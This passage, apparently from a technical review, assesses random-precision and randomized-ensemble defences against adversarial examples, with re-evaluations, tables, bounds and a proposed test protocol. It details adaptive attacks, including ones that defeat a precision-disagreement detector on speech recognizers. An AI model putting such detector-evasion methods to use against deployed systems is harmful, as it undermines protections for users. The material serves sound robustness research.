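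The paper concludes that models trained in BF16 tend to be the most robust when the formats differ, because attacks tuned to BF16's wide spacing become unstable in formats with finer spacing. This held for the CTC models, but the seq2seq model trained in FP16 did better than the one trained in BF16. The figures for the BF16 Transformer are also inconsistent. Its sentence error rates under the Carlini-Wagner attack were 86%, 30% and 0% in the three formats, an average of 38.7%, but the reported rate under random choice is 55.2%.

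### Using disagreement as an alarm

The recognizer can also run every recording at several precisions and compare the outputs. Clean speech gives almost the same transcript each time, but an adversarial recording may give different ones. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* fits a bell curve to the differences that clean recordings produce and flags a new recording whose difference is too unlikely under that curve.

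The detector's AUROC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen adversarial recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. With both attacks combined, the detector scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the CTC and seq2seq models, 0.77 to 0.86 on Whisper and 0.75 to 0.78 on the Transformer. The psychoacoustic attack on the Transformer was the hardest to detect, with scores of 0.63 and 0.64. Random precision also stopped the fewest attacks in this case, as we would expect if the transcripts seldom change with the format.

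DistriBlock, an earlier detector that examines the probabilities behind each piece of the transcript, scored between 0.94 and 0.99 and did at least as well as comparing precisions on 11 of the 12 versions. But comparing precisions needs only the outputs, which suits a service that doesn't reveal its probabilities. It is also fast, taking 0.08 seconds per recording on a CTC model, compared with 7.36 seconds for Noise Flooding, a detector that keeps adding noise until the transcript changes.

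Combining precision differences with DistriBlock's features worked best. On the German recordings, the combination scored 0.98 or 0.99, while precision differences alone scored 0.86 to 0.94.

### When the attacker knows about the precisions

None of those attacks was adapted to the defence. The paper then ran an adaptive attack on the German CTC models, with 1,000 optimization steps per recording and an objective that included evading the detector. Every attack produced the attacker's exact sentence, and the detector's AUROC fell to 0.47 or 0.48, no better than chance.

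A recording has to produce nearly the same output at every precision to evade this detector, so choosing a format at random probably wouldn't have stopped these attacks either. The result is direct evidence that one alteration can fool several precisions at once, even when ordinary attacks transfer badly between them. But it comes from three floating-point formats and recognizers without adversarial training, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true of Fu and colleagues' image classifiers.

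The adaptive attacks succeeded with only a little more noise than ordinary ones. Ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks on the same three models left the speech 19.0 to 20.0 decibels above the noise, and the adaptive attacks left it 17.4 to 18.8 decibels above. Evading a hybrid detector took much more noise. Against the hybrid that forced the most noise, the speech was at most 3.6 decibels stronger than the noise, and on the FP32 model the noise was slightly stronger than the speech. The attacks still produced the attacker's chosen sentence and the hybrid's AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.53, so the only remaining protection is that a human listener would notice the noise.

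## Does random precision keep its advantage against stronger attacks?

Random precision loses most of its advantage against PGD when the attack takes all its steps. Fu and colleagues reported gains of 12 to 14 percentage points over full precision on CIFAR-10. In a later evaluation with 20 full steps, the gain shrank to about one point on one network and disappeared on the other. The difference seems to arise because the original attack could stop as soon as it fooled the network, leaving the image so close to the decision boundary that a change of precision could undo the error.

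### A vote among three precisions

An earlier defence based on mixed precision had already failed. In *EMPIR*, Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) classified each image by majority vote among three networks. For CIFAR-10, one network ran at full precision, one had 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one used 2 bits for both. They expected the low-bit networks to resist attacks and the full-precision network to keep accuracy high on clean images. They trained the networks from different random starting weights so that each would make different mistakes. The two low-bit networks added less than 25% to storage and computing time.

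The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. The budget was ε = 0.1 for the last three attacks, more than three times the usual 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy of one full-precision network | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.54% | 72.56% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 13.38% | 48.51% |
| FGSM | 10.28% | 20.45% |
| Basic iterative, 40 steps | 11.97% | 24.59% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 10.69% | 13.55% |

These figures suggest the attacks were weak. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so it should eventually fool any network on every image, but the vote still classified almost half of the images correctly. The basic iterative method and PGD differ only in where they start, so the 11-point gap between them suggests at least one had not converged. Even the undefended full-precision network kept 10.69% accuracy under PGD, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan reduced an undefended ResNet-18 to 0.00% with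 less than a third of the budget.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the same defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by running 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' class probabilities. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. A larger budget can't make an attacker weaker, so the 13.55% accuracy at ε = 0.1 must have been far too high.

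The original attack averaged the gradients of only the networks that had voted for the winning class. A network in the minority had no influence on the next step, so that step could return it to the correct answer. The averaged attack includes all three networks at every step. It doesn't match the voting rule exactly, because two wrong networks are enough to win the vote, however confident the third one is. Tramèr and colleagues knew this and planned to refine the loss if the simple version failed, but it worked immediately.

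This result doesn't settle whether random precision works. A vote always uses the same three networks, so the attacker knows which function to fool, while a device with random precision uses a single bit width that the attacker can't predict. The networks in the vote also had little robustness of their own. When Sen and colleagues used networks adversarially trained with FGSM, the vote scored only 14.74% under PGD. Fu and colleagues adversarially trained their networks with PGD, which gives about 51% robust accuracy at full precision without any random choice. A better attack is therefore unlikely to reduce their accuracy to almost nothing, but it might reduce it to the level of adversarial training alone.

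### The defence's own stress tests

Fu and colleagues tested random precision against several attacks besides ordinary PGD. The table shows their results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the perturbation budget given on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Attack | Budget | Full precision | Random precision | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 8 | 47.18% | 54.56% | 7.4 |
| AutoAttack | 12 | 27.59% | 35.83% | 8.2 |
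| Carlini-Wagner, limit on peak change | 8 | 57.88% | 71.44% | 13.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, limit on peak change | 12 | 46.70% | 65.57% | 18.9 |
| Bandits | 8 | 59.75% | 71.75% | 12.0 |
| Bandits | 12 | 46.04% | 70.52% | 24.5 |
| PGD-20 on the averaged outputs | 8 | 51.17% | 60.14% | 9.0 |

Only the attack on the averaged outputs is designed for this defence. The attacker knows which precisions the device may use and runs PGD on the network's output averaged over all of them. This attack left 60.14% accuracy, five points less than ordinary PGD aimed at one guessed precision. But AutoAttack, a general-purpose attack, left only 54.56%. The network's robust accuracy can therefore be no higher than 54.56%, and the attack on the averaged outputs missed many adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

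Running the adaptive attack for 100 steps instead of 20 barely changed accuracy, which went from 60.14% to 60.08% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.58% to 37.89% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack reduced accuracy further, so the adaptive attack had not found every adversarial example within the budget. It either got stuck or didn't make full use of its steps.

The Bandits results are the strangest. Bandits has no access to the gradient, so it estimates a useful direction from the network's outputs. When the budget rose from 8 to 12, accuracy fell by 13.7 points at full precision but only 1.2 with random precision. On WideResNet-32, it fell by 13.7 points at full precision and 1.5 with random precision. A budget of 12 allows every alteration that a budget of 8 allows and many more, so the attack should have become much stronger against both full and random precision.

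Fu and colleagues take the gain of up to 24.5 points under Bandits as evidence that random precision doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients, since an attack that never uses the gradient can't be misled by it. That argument works if the network gives the same output each time it receives the same input, but not if it draws a new precision for every query, because its outputs are then unreliable too.

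Suppose that a small trial change to an image raises the loss by 0.02 at every precision, while switching between two random precisions changes the loss by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. An attacker who compares one query before the trial change with one after it would see the loss rise only about 53% of the time. To reduce the noise to 0.01, the attacker would need to average about 900 comparisons. A query attack that doesn't average will change the image almost at random, and an adversarially trained network is robust to random changes. That would explain why a larger budget made so little difference, without implying that adversarial examples are rare.

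### Why stopping early favours a random defence

In 2022, Dong, Chen and colleagues re-evaluated random precision in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense* as a rival to their own randomized defence. According to their supplement, the original evaluation of *Double-Win Quant* stopped each attack as soon as the network misclassified the image, so PGD-20 ran for at most 20 steps. This is weaker than the ordinary attack. They call the setting adaptive because the number of steps varies between images, not because the attack is adapted to the defence.

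Early stopping, which ends an attack once the network misclassifies the image, doesn't affect the score of a network with one fixed precision. If the network misclassifies an image after six of the 20 steps, it will misclassify the same image when the evaluator tests it, so the last 14 steps wouldn't change the result. But the evaluator tests a device with random precision at a newly drawn bit width, and an image that only just fools one width may well be classified correctly at another. Early stopping therefore raises the random defence's score but not the full-precision baseline's, which makes the comparison unfair.

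In the three-input classifier described earlier, changing each input by 0.20 fools only the full-precision version, while changing each by 0.25 also fools the rounded one. If an attack on the full-precision version stops at 0.20, switching to the rounded version looks like a working defence, even when the budget allows 0.25.

Stopping early can help against a fixed defence. When Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to attack another ensemble, they accepted any image produced along the way that fooled it, even if the final image didn't. This made their attack stronger because the ensemble would give the same wrong answer again. With a random defence, one wrong answer shows only that the image works for one draw, so the attacker should keep changing the image until it works for as many draws as possible.

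### The networks under all 20 steps

Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the official code of *Double-Win Quant* and used its published WideResNet-32 models. The table compares their PGD-20 results with those of Fu and colleagues, whose smaller network was a PreActResNet-18.

| Dataset and network | Full precision, Fu and colleagues | Random precision, Fu and colleagues | Random precision, early stopping, Dong and colleagues | Random precision, all 20 steps, Dong and colleagues |
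|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.17% | 65.15% | 65.77% | 52.18% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32 | 54.61% | 66.75% | 66.75% | 53.96% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 27.97% | 41.74% | 41.75% | 29.98% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32 | 31.06% | 40.45% | 40.45% | 32.46% |

When the attack used all 20 steps, random precision was between 0.7 points worse and 2.0 points better than adversarial training at full precision. On 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about half a point, and retraining the network can easily change it by more. The two small differences on CIFAR-10 are therefore not evidence of a gain or a loss. The gains on CIFAR-100 are slightly larger, but they also come from comparing separate training runs by different groups.

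The ResNet-18 results are the best evidence that early stopping caused the original gains. A newly trained network scored 65.77% with early stopping, close to the original 65.15%, but only 52.18% without it. On CIFAR-100, the early-stopped score was within 0.01 points of the original. The WideResNet-32 results are weaker evidence because their early-stopped scores and clean accuracies are identical to the original figures. Dong and colleagues probably copied these figures, since a network that draws its precision at random is unlikely to give identical results in two separate tests.

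Early stopping would also explain why the original gains grew with the budget and why 100 steps were little more effective than 20. An attack that stops just past the boundary doesn't use the extra budget, and most successful attacks probably ended long before step 20.

The full-step result also suggests that attacks transfer much better between two bit widths of one network than between two separately trained networks. If the attacker picked one of 13 widths at random, average accuracy was at most 56.5% when the guess was wrong, even assuming that every correct guess reduced accuracy to zero. Mądry and colleagues' robust network kept 64.2% accuracy when the attack came from a separately trained copy. The almost complete transfer between the full-precision and 8-bit EEG decoders is consistent with this difference.

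The attack on averaged outputs now looks even weaker. It left accuracy at 60.14%, eight points higher than PGD did when it ran all 20 steps against one guessed precision. An attack that accounts for every precision should do at least about as well as one that guesses. The early-stopping rule may have applied to this attack too. If it did, the score is weak evidence of how the defense would hold up against attackers who know the full set of precisions.

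Random precision kept a small advantage under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues measured accuracy of 49.70% for ResNet-18 and 53.30% for WideResNet-32, compared with full-precision baselines of 47.18% and 51.66%. The gains were 2.5 and 1.6 points, down from about seven points in the original tests.

Randomness may account for part of the remaining advantage. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than PGD-20 at full precision, but by only 0.7 to 2.5 points more with random precision. This smaller difference is consistent with the network's changing answers partly disrupting the attack.

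Even the original 54.56% was well below the scores claimed by the leading defences a few years later. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a claimed 72% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget as close to or above the best results of the time. Those defences used other networks and training methods, so the comparison is weak evidence about random precision itself, but a gain of two points is small next to the gap between these scores.

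### How far to trust the re-evaluation

Dong and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so they had a reason to want random precision to score badly. They also didn't measure their own full-precision baseline in this comparison, so the closeness to 51.17% and 54.61% depends on another group's figures. A stricter test would train and attack the full-precision and random precision networks with the same code.

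The claim about early stopping also comes from them. Fu and colleagues give the number of steps and restarts in their attacks but mention no stopping rule. The early-stopped ResNet-18 scores match the original ones almost perfectly, which is strong indirect support for the claim, and readers can check it directly in the public code of *Double-Win Quant*.

The results for the competing defence, which chooses at random among types of normalization in the network's layers, call for more caution. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, it scored 59.79% under PGD-20 but 66.35% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes attacks that are normally at least as strong as PGD, so the higher score means that AutoAttack missed adversarial examples that a simpler attack had found. The same happened on WideResNet-32 and on CIFAR-100, where the gap reached 6.9 points. It did not happen with the random precision networks,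 so it casts more doubt on the competing defence's advantage than on the low scores for random precision.

Early stopping also inflated that defence's score, from 59.79% to 78.58%. The problem therefore isn't specific to numerical precision, and it would inflate the score of any defence that changes the network between the attack and the test.

Dong and colleagues also repeated the PGD test of their defence ten times and found accuracies between 59.15% and 60.72%. This shows that random draws hardly affect the average, but a weak attack can give equally stable results. Their theorem bounds how often an attack on one version of a network also fools another, and the bound falls as the versions' gradients become less alike. But it covers only alterations computed on one version, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who optimizes for both.

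Weaker evidence suggests that the same evaluation method was also used for other defences. In a GitHub discussion titled *EOT attack can break through this method*, a user reported 38% accuracy under PGD-20 for RPF, another random defence, instead of the expected 60%. The reply said that the evaluation followed the protocol of *Double-Win Quant*. The post doesn't describe the user's attack in enough detail to show what caused the difference.

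### Averaging over the random choice

Expectation over transformation, the EOT in that title, is the standard way to attack a randomized network. Instead of following the gradient for one random draw, the attacker follows the average over many. For a network f_r whose behaviour depends on a random choice r, Tramèr and colleagues write it as

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ over i of ∇ₓ f_{r_i}(x),

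where each r_i is an independent draw. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can run the network n times, compute a gradient each time and take the mean. The same holds if the attacker averages the loss instead of the output.

When the defence picks a bit width at random from a known set of 13, the attacker doesn't need to sample. Running the network once at each width gives the exact average, which makes the method the same as the joint attack on every precision. This shortcut doesn't work against defences that add random noise to the image, because the noise can take infinitely many values.

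Averaging matters because the gradient at a single randomly drawn width can point the wrong way most of the time. Suppose raising one pixel increases the loss with slope 4 at four of the 13 widths and lowers it with slope 1 at the other nine. The average slope is (4 · 4 − 9 · 1)/13, or about +0.54, so the attacker should raise the pixel. But PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so if it draws a new width for each step, it will lower the pixel in nine steps out of 13 on average.

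The attacker also has to decide what to average. Suppose a network with two classes assigns the true class a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 at three precisions, so it is already wrong at the third. If a small change to the image affects the logits equally strongly at all three, the precisions influence the attacker's next step as follows.

| Probability of the true class | Share of influence, averaged losses | Share of influence, averaged outputs | Share of influence, capped gap |
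|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% | 21% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 21% | 0% |

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the slope at each precision is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. The attack therefore spends most of its effort on the precision that it has already fooled. Averaging the output probabilities makes the slope proportional to p(1 − p), which favours the precision where the network is undecided. The last column uses

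Σ over q in Q of min( m_q(x + δ), κ ),

where m_q is the lead of the best wrong class at q bits and κ is a margin, set to 1 in this example. Once a precision is wrong by more than κ, it stops contributing, and the attack concentrates on the others.

None of these choices is always best. The capped gap weights every precision equally, even one that may be impossible to fool within the budget, while averaged outputs give such a precision less weight. An evaluator should try several choices and keep the strongest result for each image.

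### A random defence that lost most of its score

Zhang and colleagues' study of one defence shows how much these details can matter. The defence makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network with a sorting rule called CrossMax. It uses no adversarial training. The researchers trained the defence with the official code, tested it on 100 images at ε = 8/255, and improved the attack in stages.

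| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with expectation over transformation | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further draws and steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Expectation over transformation alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about five points. Replacing the CrossMax rule during the attack lowered it by 21 points, because the rule had masked the gradient, and the final changes lowered it by another 16. The other version of the attack averaged 100 draws per step, and using more did not consistently improve it.

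Random precision is unlikely to fall as far, since adversarial training gives it real robustness. The case is more relevant to random precision's AutoAttack scores. Ordinary AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy on a network whose true robustness was at most 11.3%, so random precision's remaining gains of 1.6 and 2.5 points could easily disappear under an attack that handles the randomness properly.

### Which signs of masking appear

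Athalye and colleagues list several behaviours that point to masked gradients, and Fu and colleagues write that random precision shows none of them. The published results only partly support that claim.

| Sign of masking | Result with random precision on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack does better than one with many steps | Absent. FGSM left 58.31% and PGD-20 left 52.18% in the tests by Dong and colleagues. |
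| An attack without gradients does better than one with gradients | Absent. Bandits left 71.75% and PGD-20 left 65.15% in the tests by Fu and colleagues. |
| A larger budget hardly helps the attack | Present under Bandits, where accuracy went from 71.75% to 70.52%. |
| An attack without a budget fails on some images | Unclear. A Carlini-Wagner attack left 80.02% in the tests by Dong and colleagues, when clean accuracy was 82.84%. |

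The Carlini-Wagner result may be unrelated to masked gradients, because the attack stops near the decision boundary and its examples often fail at another precision. The result for attacks without gradients is also weak evidence against masking, because a query attack can reveal masking only if it works, and the random answers probably prevented it from working. Popovic and colleagues had good reason to warn in their title that passing this checklist gives a false sense of security.

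A simpler check is to give the attacker a very large budget. At ε = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues were therefore suspicious of a defence that kept nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. They found numerical problems in the gradient, and a corrected attack reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 5%.

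### A test that could settle the question

A convincing test would attack every precision at once and then measure the result without any randomness. It would have these parts:

1. Train a full-precision network and a random precision network with the same code, the same number of updates and several random seeds. A gain that is smaller than the difference between seeds isn't evidence for the defence.
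2. Attack each of the 13 bit widths directly and test the examples at all 13. The matched results show how well the network resists an attacker who knows the current precision, and the others show what a wrong guess costs.
3. Run the joint attack with the exact average over all 13 widths at each step, and don't stop when one of them fails. Keep the image that fools the most widths.
4. Repeat the attack with averaged losses, averaged outputs and the capped gap. On CIFAR-10, also aim at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, since an attack on one chosen class sometimes succeeds where a general one gets stuck.
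5. Increase the steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different ensemble, a larger step size cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%, raising the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A second kind of attack then brought it to zero.
6. Vary the budget from zero to half the brightness range. Accuracy should fall steadily and end at chance.
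7. Run AutoAttack's version for randomized defences, which averages the gradient over repeated draws, as well as the ordinary version on each fixed width.

The score should come from running every finished image at all 13 widths. This gives the exact expected accuracy for a device that draws each width equally often, unaffected by lucky draws. It also shows how many images fool at least one width and how many fool all of them, which matters if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. The test should include images that some widths misclassify even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked such images too, because a random network may classify them correctly on the next draw.

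The joint attack is practical to run. With 100 steps and 13 widths, it takes 1,300 forward and backward passes per image for each restart. An attack with 400 steps and 100 draws per step, the upper end of what Zhang and colleagues used, takes 40,000.

Evaluators can check whether an attack is strong enough by running it on a network they know is vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues describe a test that retrains only the last layer of the defended network, so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. If the attack misses some of these examples, it is too weak to test the defence. The original attack on the multi-resolution defence passed this test on only 60% of images.

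An evaluation can also overstate an attack's strength. An earlier version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be several times larger than allowed. They fixed the error and now save the finished images to disk, where a separate program checks the size of the total change and tests the images on the original defence.

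## What is the most that a random choice among precisions can gain?

A random choice among precisions can beat the best single precision only if, on some inputs, the attacker needs different alterations to fool different precisions. If one alteration fools every vulnerable precision, the random choice gains nothing. With two equally robust precisions, the gain is half the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either one but not both with the same alteration. Random choices among separately trained robust networks gained about three to five percentage points on CIFAR-10 against a strong attack. A random choice among precisions that share one set of weights will probably gain less.

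### The game between the device and the attacker

The device's owner fixes a probability α_q for each precision q. The attacker knows these probabilities and the weights, and picks one alteration for each input before the device draws. The worst-case expected accuracy is

A(α) = E[ min over |δ| ≤ ε of Σ over q in Q of α_q · 1[ f_q(x + δ) = y ] ].

The sum is the chance that the device answers correctly. The attacker minimizes this chance for each input, and the expectation averages the minimum over inputs. If the device always uses one precision, A is that precision's robust accuracy under a perfect attack.

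Take two precisions, and let the device pick the first with probability p. The inputs fall into five groups.

| What the attacker can do within the budget | Share of inputs | Chance of a correct answer | Points of accuracy at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool both with one alteration | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Fool either one, but never both together | 5% | the smaller of p and 1 − p | 2.5 |
| Fool only the first | 2% | 1 − p | 1 |
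| Fool only the second | 3% | p | 1.5 |
| Fool neither | 45% | 1 | 45 |

The first precision alone scores 45 + 3 = 48%, the second alone scores 45 + 2 = 47%, and an even random choice scores 50%. Call the shares in the last four rows D, F₁, F₂ and N. The even choice scores N + (D + F₁ + F₂)/2 and the first precision scores N + F₂, so the gain over the first precision is

(D + F₁ − F₂)/2 = (5 + 2 − 3)/2 = 2 points.

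The gain over the second is (5 + 3 − 2)/2 = 3 points. If D were zero and those inputs moved to the first row, the even choice would score 47.5%. This is the average of the two precisions' scores and half a point below the better one.

Uneven probabilities don't help here. Accuracy is 52 − 4p when p is above 1/2 and 47 + 6p when p is below it, so it peaks at p = 1/2. The attacker can hold the device to 50% without knowing p by aiming at the first precision 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time on the 5% of inputs where no single alteration fools both. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves more generally that when both sides may randomize, the defender can guarantee the same accuracy, to within any small margin, whichever side has to commit first.

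A matrix of transfer results can make this pair of precisions look much better. Suppose an ordinary attack on one precision also fools the other on only 27% of inputs, although an alteration that fools both exists for 45%. Accuracy is then 48% or 47% when the network runs at the precision that was attacked and 73% when it runs at the other, for an average of 60.25% over the four combinations. The extra ten points appear because the attacker didn't look for alterations that fool both precisions.

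### Limits for any number of precisions

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) proved in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that the best policy for any two classifiers is either to choose each with equal probability or to always use one of them. The even choice is better exactly when D is larger than the difference between their robust accuracies, as in the example, where D is 5 and the difference is 1. Fu and colleagues suggested that a device could draw its more robust precisions more often, but with only two precisions, uneven weights never beat the better of an even choice and always using the more robust precision. With three classifiers, uneven weights such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 can be best.

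Their bounds cover any number of classifiers and make no assumptions about how the classifiers work. Let η₁ ≤ … ≤ η_M be the shares of inputs on which a perfect attack fools each classifier. Then for any choice of probabilities the attack succeeds with an average probability η(α) that satisfies

min over k of η_k/k ≤ η(α) ≤ η_M.

The right-hand side means that a random choice of precision is never less robust than the least robust precision in the set. If all the precisions are about equally robust, the owner risks little by randomizing, at least when the attacker has a single try.

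The left-hand side limits the gain, but only loosely. In the two-precision example, η is 52% for one precision and 53% for the other, so the attack must succeed at least 26.5% of the time and accuracy can't exceed 73.5%. If an attacker can fool each of 13 precisions on half of the inputs, the bound allows up to 96.2% accuracy, but reaching it would require that no alteration fools two of the 13. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that in practice attacks transfer between classifiers, which makes it hard to get a large share of inputs on which no alteration fools more than one classifier.

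For an even choice among 13 widths, the accuracy depends on K, the largest number of widths that one alteration can fool on a given image:

A = 1 − E[K]/13.

This lets us translate a claimed score into a claim about overlap. Fu and colleagues' smaller network scored 51.17% at full precision and 65.15% with random precision. If an attacker can fool each width on the same 48.83% of images, a true score of 65.15% would mean that the best alteration for such an image fools 9.3 of the 13 widths on average. The 52.18% measured later with full-length attacks corresponds to 12.7 of 13.

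### A theorem in favour of randomization

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture does better in the worst case. The mixture uses the original classifier h₁ most of the time and a second classifier h₂ for the rest. They choose h₂ as the best response to the optimal attack on h₁, so that it classifies h₁'s adversarial examples correctly.

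In their illustration, an attacker can fool the original classifier on 8 points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which protects 5 of these points and exposes 4 others, leaving 7 vulnerable. Against the mixture, 2 of the old attacks always work, the other 6 work half the time, and 3 new ones also work half the time. The expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

The theorem assumes a different attacker from the result that an even choice or a single classifier is always best for a pair, which is why the two seem to conflict. Pinot and colleagues give the attacker a penalty λ between 0 and 1 for every input it alters (or, in a second version, for the distance it moves each input). Their mixture must pick h₁ with a probability above both λ and 1 − λ.

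Suppose the penalty λ for altering an image is 0.2 and the device picks h₁ with probability 0.9. Before randomization, a successful attack on h₁ was worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the attacker. Now it works only 90% of the time, so it is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An attack that fools only h₂ works 10% of the time and is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the attacker doesn't attempt it. The mixture gains because the penalty deters the attacker from exploiting h₂'s weaknesses. As λ falls towards zero, the required probability of h₁ rises towards 1, and the mixture approaches h₁ alone. The usual test of robust accuracy has no such penalty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain there.

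Pinot and colleagues also trained such mixtures. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, they reported 55% accuracy for the mixtures under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

### How an averaged attack can miss both classifiers

That adaptive attack follows the gradient of the expected loss, computed exactly from the known probabilities. It can still fail badly, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. For linear classifiers, the averaged gradient is a weighted sum of their weight vectors, so the attack behaves like PGD against an auxiliary classifier with those summed weights. The device may never use that classifier.

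In a simple example, the device picks between two classifiers with equal probability. Both read the same two inputs, which the attacker can change by δ₁ and δ₂, each at most 1 in either direction. The classifiers' scores are 2 − 2δ₁ + δ₂ and 2 + δ₁ − 2δ₂, and a positive score is correct.

| Attack | Change (δ₁, δ₂) | First score | Second score | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 100% |
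| Averaged gradient | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Aimed at the first | (1, −1) | −1 | 5 | 50% |
| Aimed at the second | (−1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 50% |

Starting from the clean input, the averaged attack lowers both scores a little and gets stuck before either classifier fails. An attack on just one classifier succeeds half the time. The capped gap, another way of combining precisions in a joint attack, would also select (1, 1) here. A test of random precision should therefore also attack each bit width separately.

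Their ARC attack (short for attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers) goes through the classifiers one by one, starting with the most probable:

1. Approximate the current classifier as linear near the image, and find its closest decision boundary.
2. Combine the alteration so far with a push across that boundary, strong enough to cross it if the step size allows.
3. Keep the new alteration only if the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble doesn't rise.

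The attack repeats this over several rounds. For linear classifiers that all start out correct, ARC provably finds an alteration that fools at least one of them whenever such an alteration exists, but it may not find the alteration that fools the most classifiers.

The table compares the two attacks on mixtures that Dbouk and Shanbhag built using the method of Pinot and colleagues. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except on ImageNet, where it was 4/255.

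| Dataset and network | Single robust network, PGD | Mixture, adaptive PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under ARC, the apparent gain of 10 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 becomes a small loss. The loss is smaller than the table suggests, because ARC is also somewhat stronger than PGD against a single network. ARC left the single ResNet-20 at 42.36% accuracy, 1.7 points above the mixture.

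A simple calculation would have shown that the 61.10% score was too high. The device used the robust network about 90% of the time, and PGD aimed at that network alone reduced its accuracy to 45.66%. Even if the second network classified every attacked image correctly, the mixture would score at most 0.9 × 45.66 + 0.1 × 100, or about 51%. Ten random restarts didn't improve the averaged attack, which still left 62.95% accuracy.

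The same paper shows that poor transfer between networks does not guarantee that a random choice among them is robust. It tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes ensemble members vulnerable to different alterations. Each network kept about 87% accuracy under attacks made on the others, but almost none under attacks made on itself. With an even random choice among the three at ε = 8/255, the averaged attack left 43.36% accuracy and ARC left 14.88%. By the formula for K, with 3 in place of 13, ARC's alterations fooled 2.55 of the three networks on average.

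### Gains that survive a strong attack

Mixtures do better when every network in them is robust. In their second paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag compared one adversarially trained network with random choices among several. They trained some sets of networks independently from different random starting weights, and others with their own method, BARRE, which starts each new network from the previous one and trains it on adversarial examples computed against the whole mixture. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC at ε = 8/255.

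| Network | Networks in the mixture | One network | Independent training | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

The gains are 2.7 to 3.8 points with independent training and 3.4 to 5.4 with BARRE. In the earlier paper, eight independently trained ResNet-20s gained less than 3 points when the budget limited the overall length of the change. Sets like these would appear to gain far more against an attacker who guesses a single network. The transfer rates between Mądry and colleagues' separately trained networks implied a gain of about 13 points for 13 copies.

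These results suggest a rough ceiling of three or four points on the gain from random precision. The gain should be smaller than that, because the bit widths of one network share their weights, and the full-length attacks indicate that adversarial examples transfer better between them than between separately trained networks. There should therefore be fewer inputs on which no single alteration fools every bit width. This is an inference, since Dbouk and Shanbhag didn't test shared weights. A training method could increase the share of such inputs. BARRE's training added 0.3 to 1.6 points over independent training, and it resembles the joint objective for several bit widths in that both use alterations computed against all members at once.

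Randomization still requires less computation. Averaging the outputs of four ResNet-18s on every image reached 52.15%, while choosing one of BARRE's four at random reached 52.13% with a quarter of the computation.

### Trying the same image again

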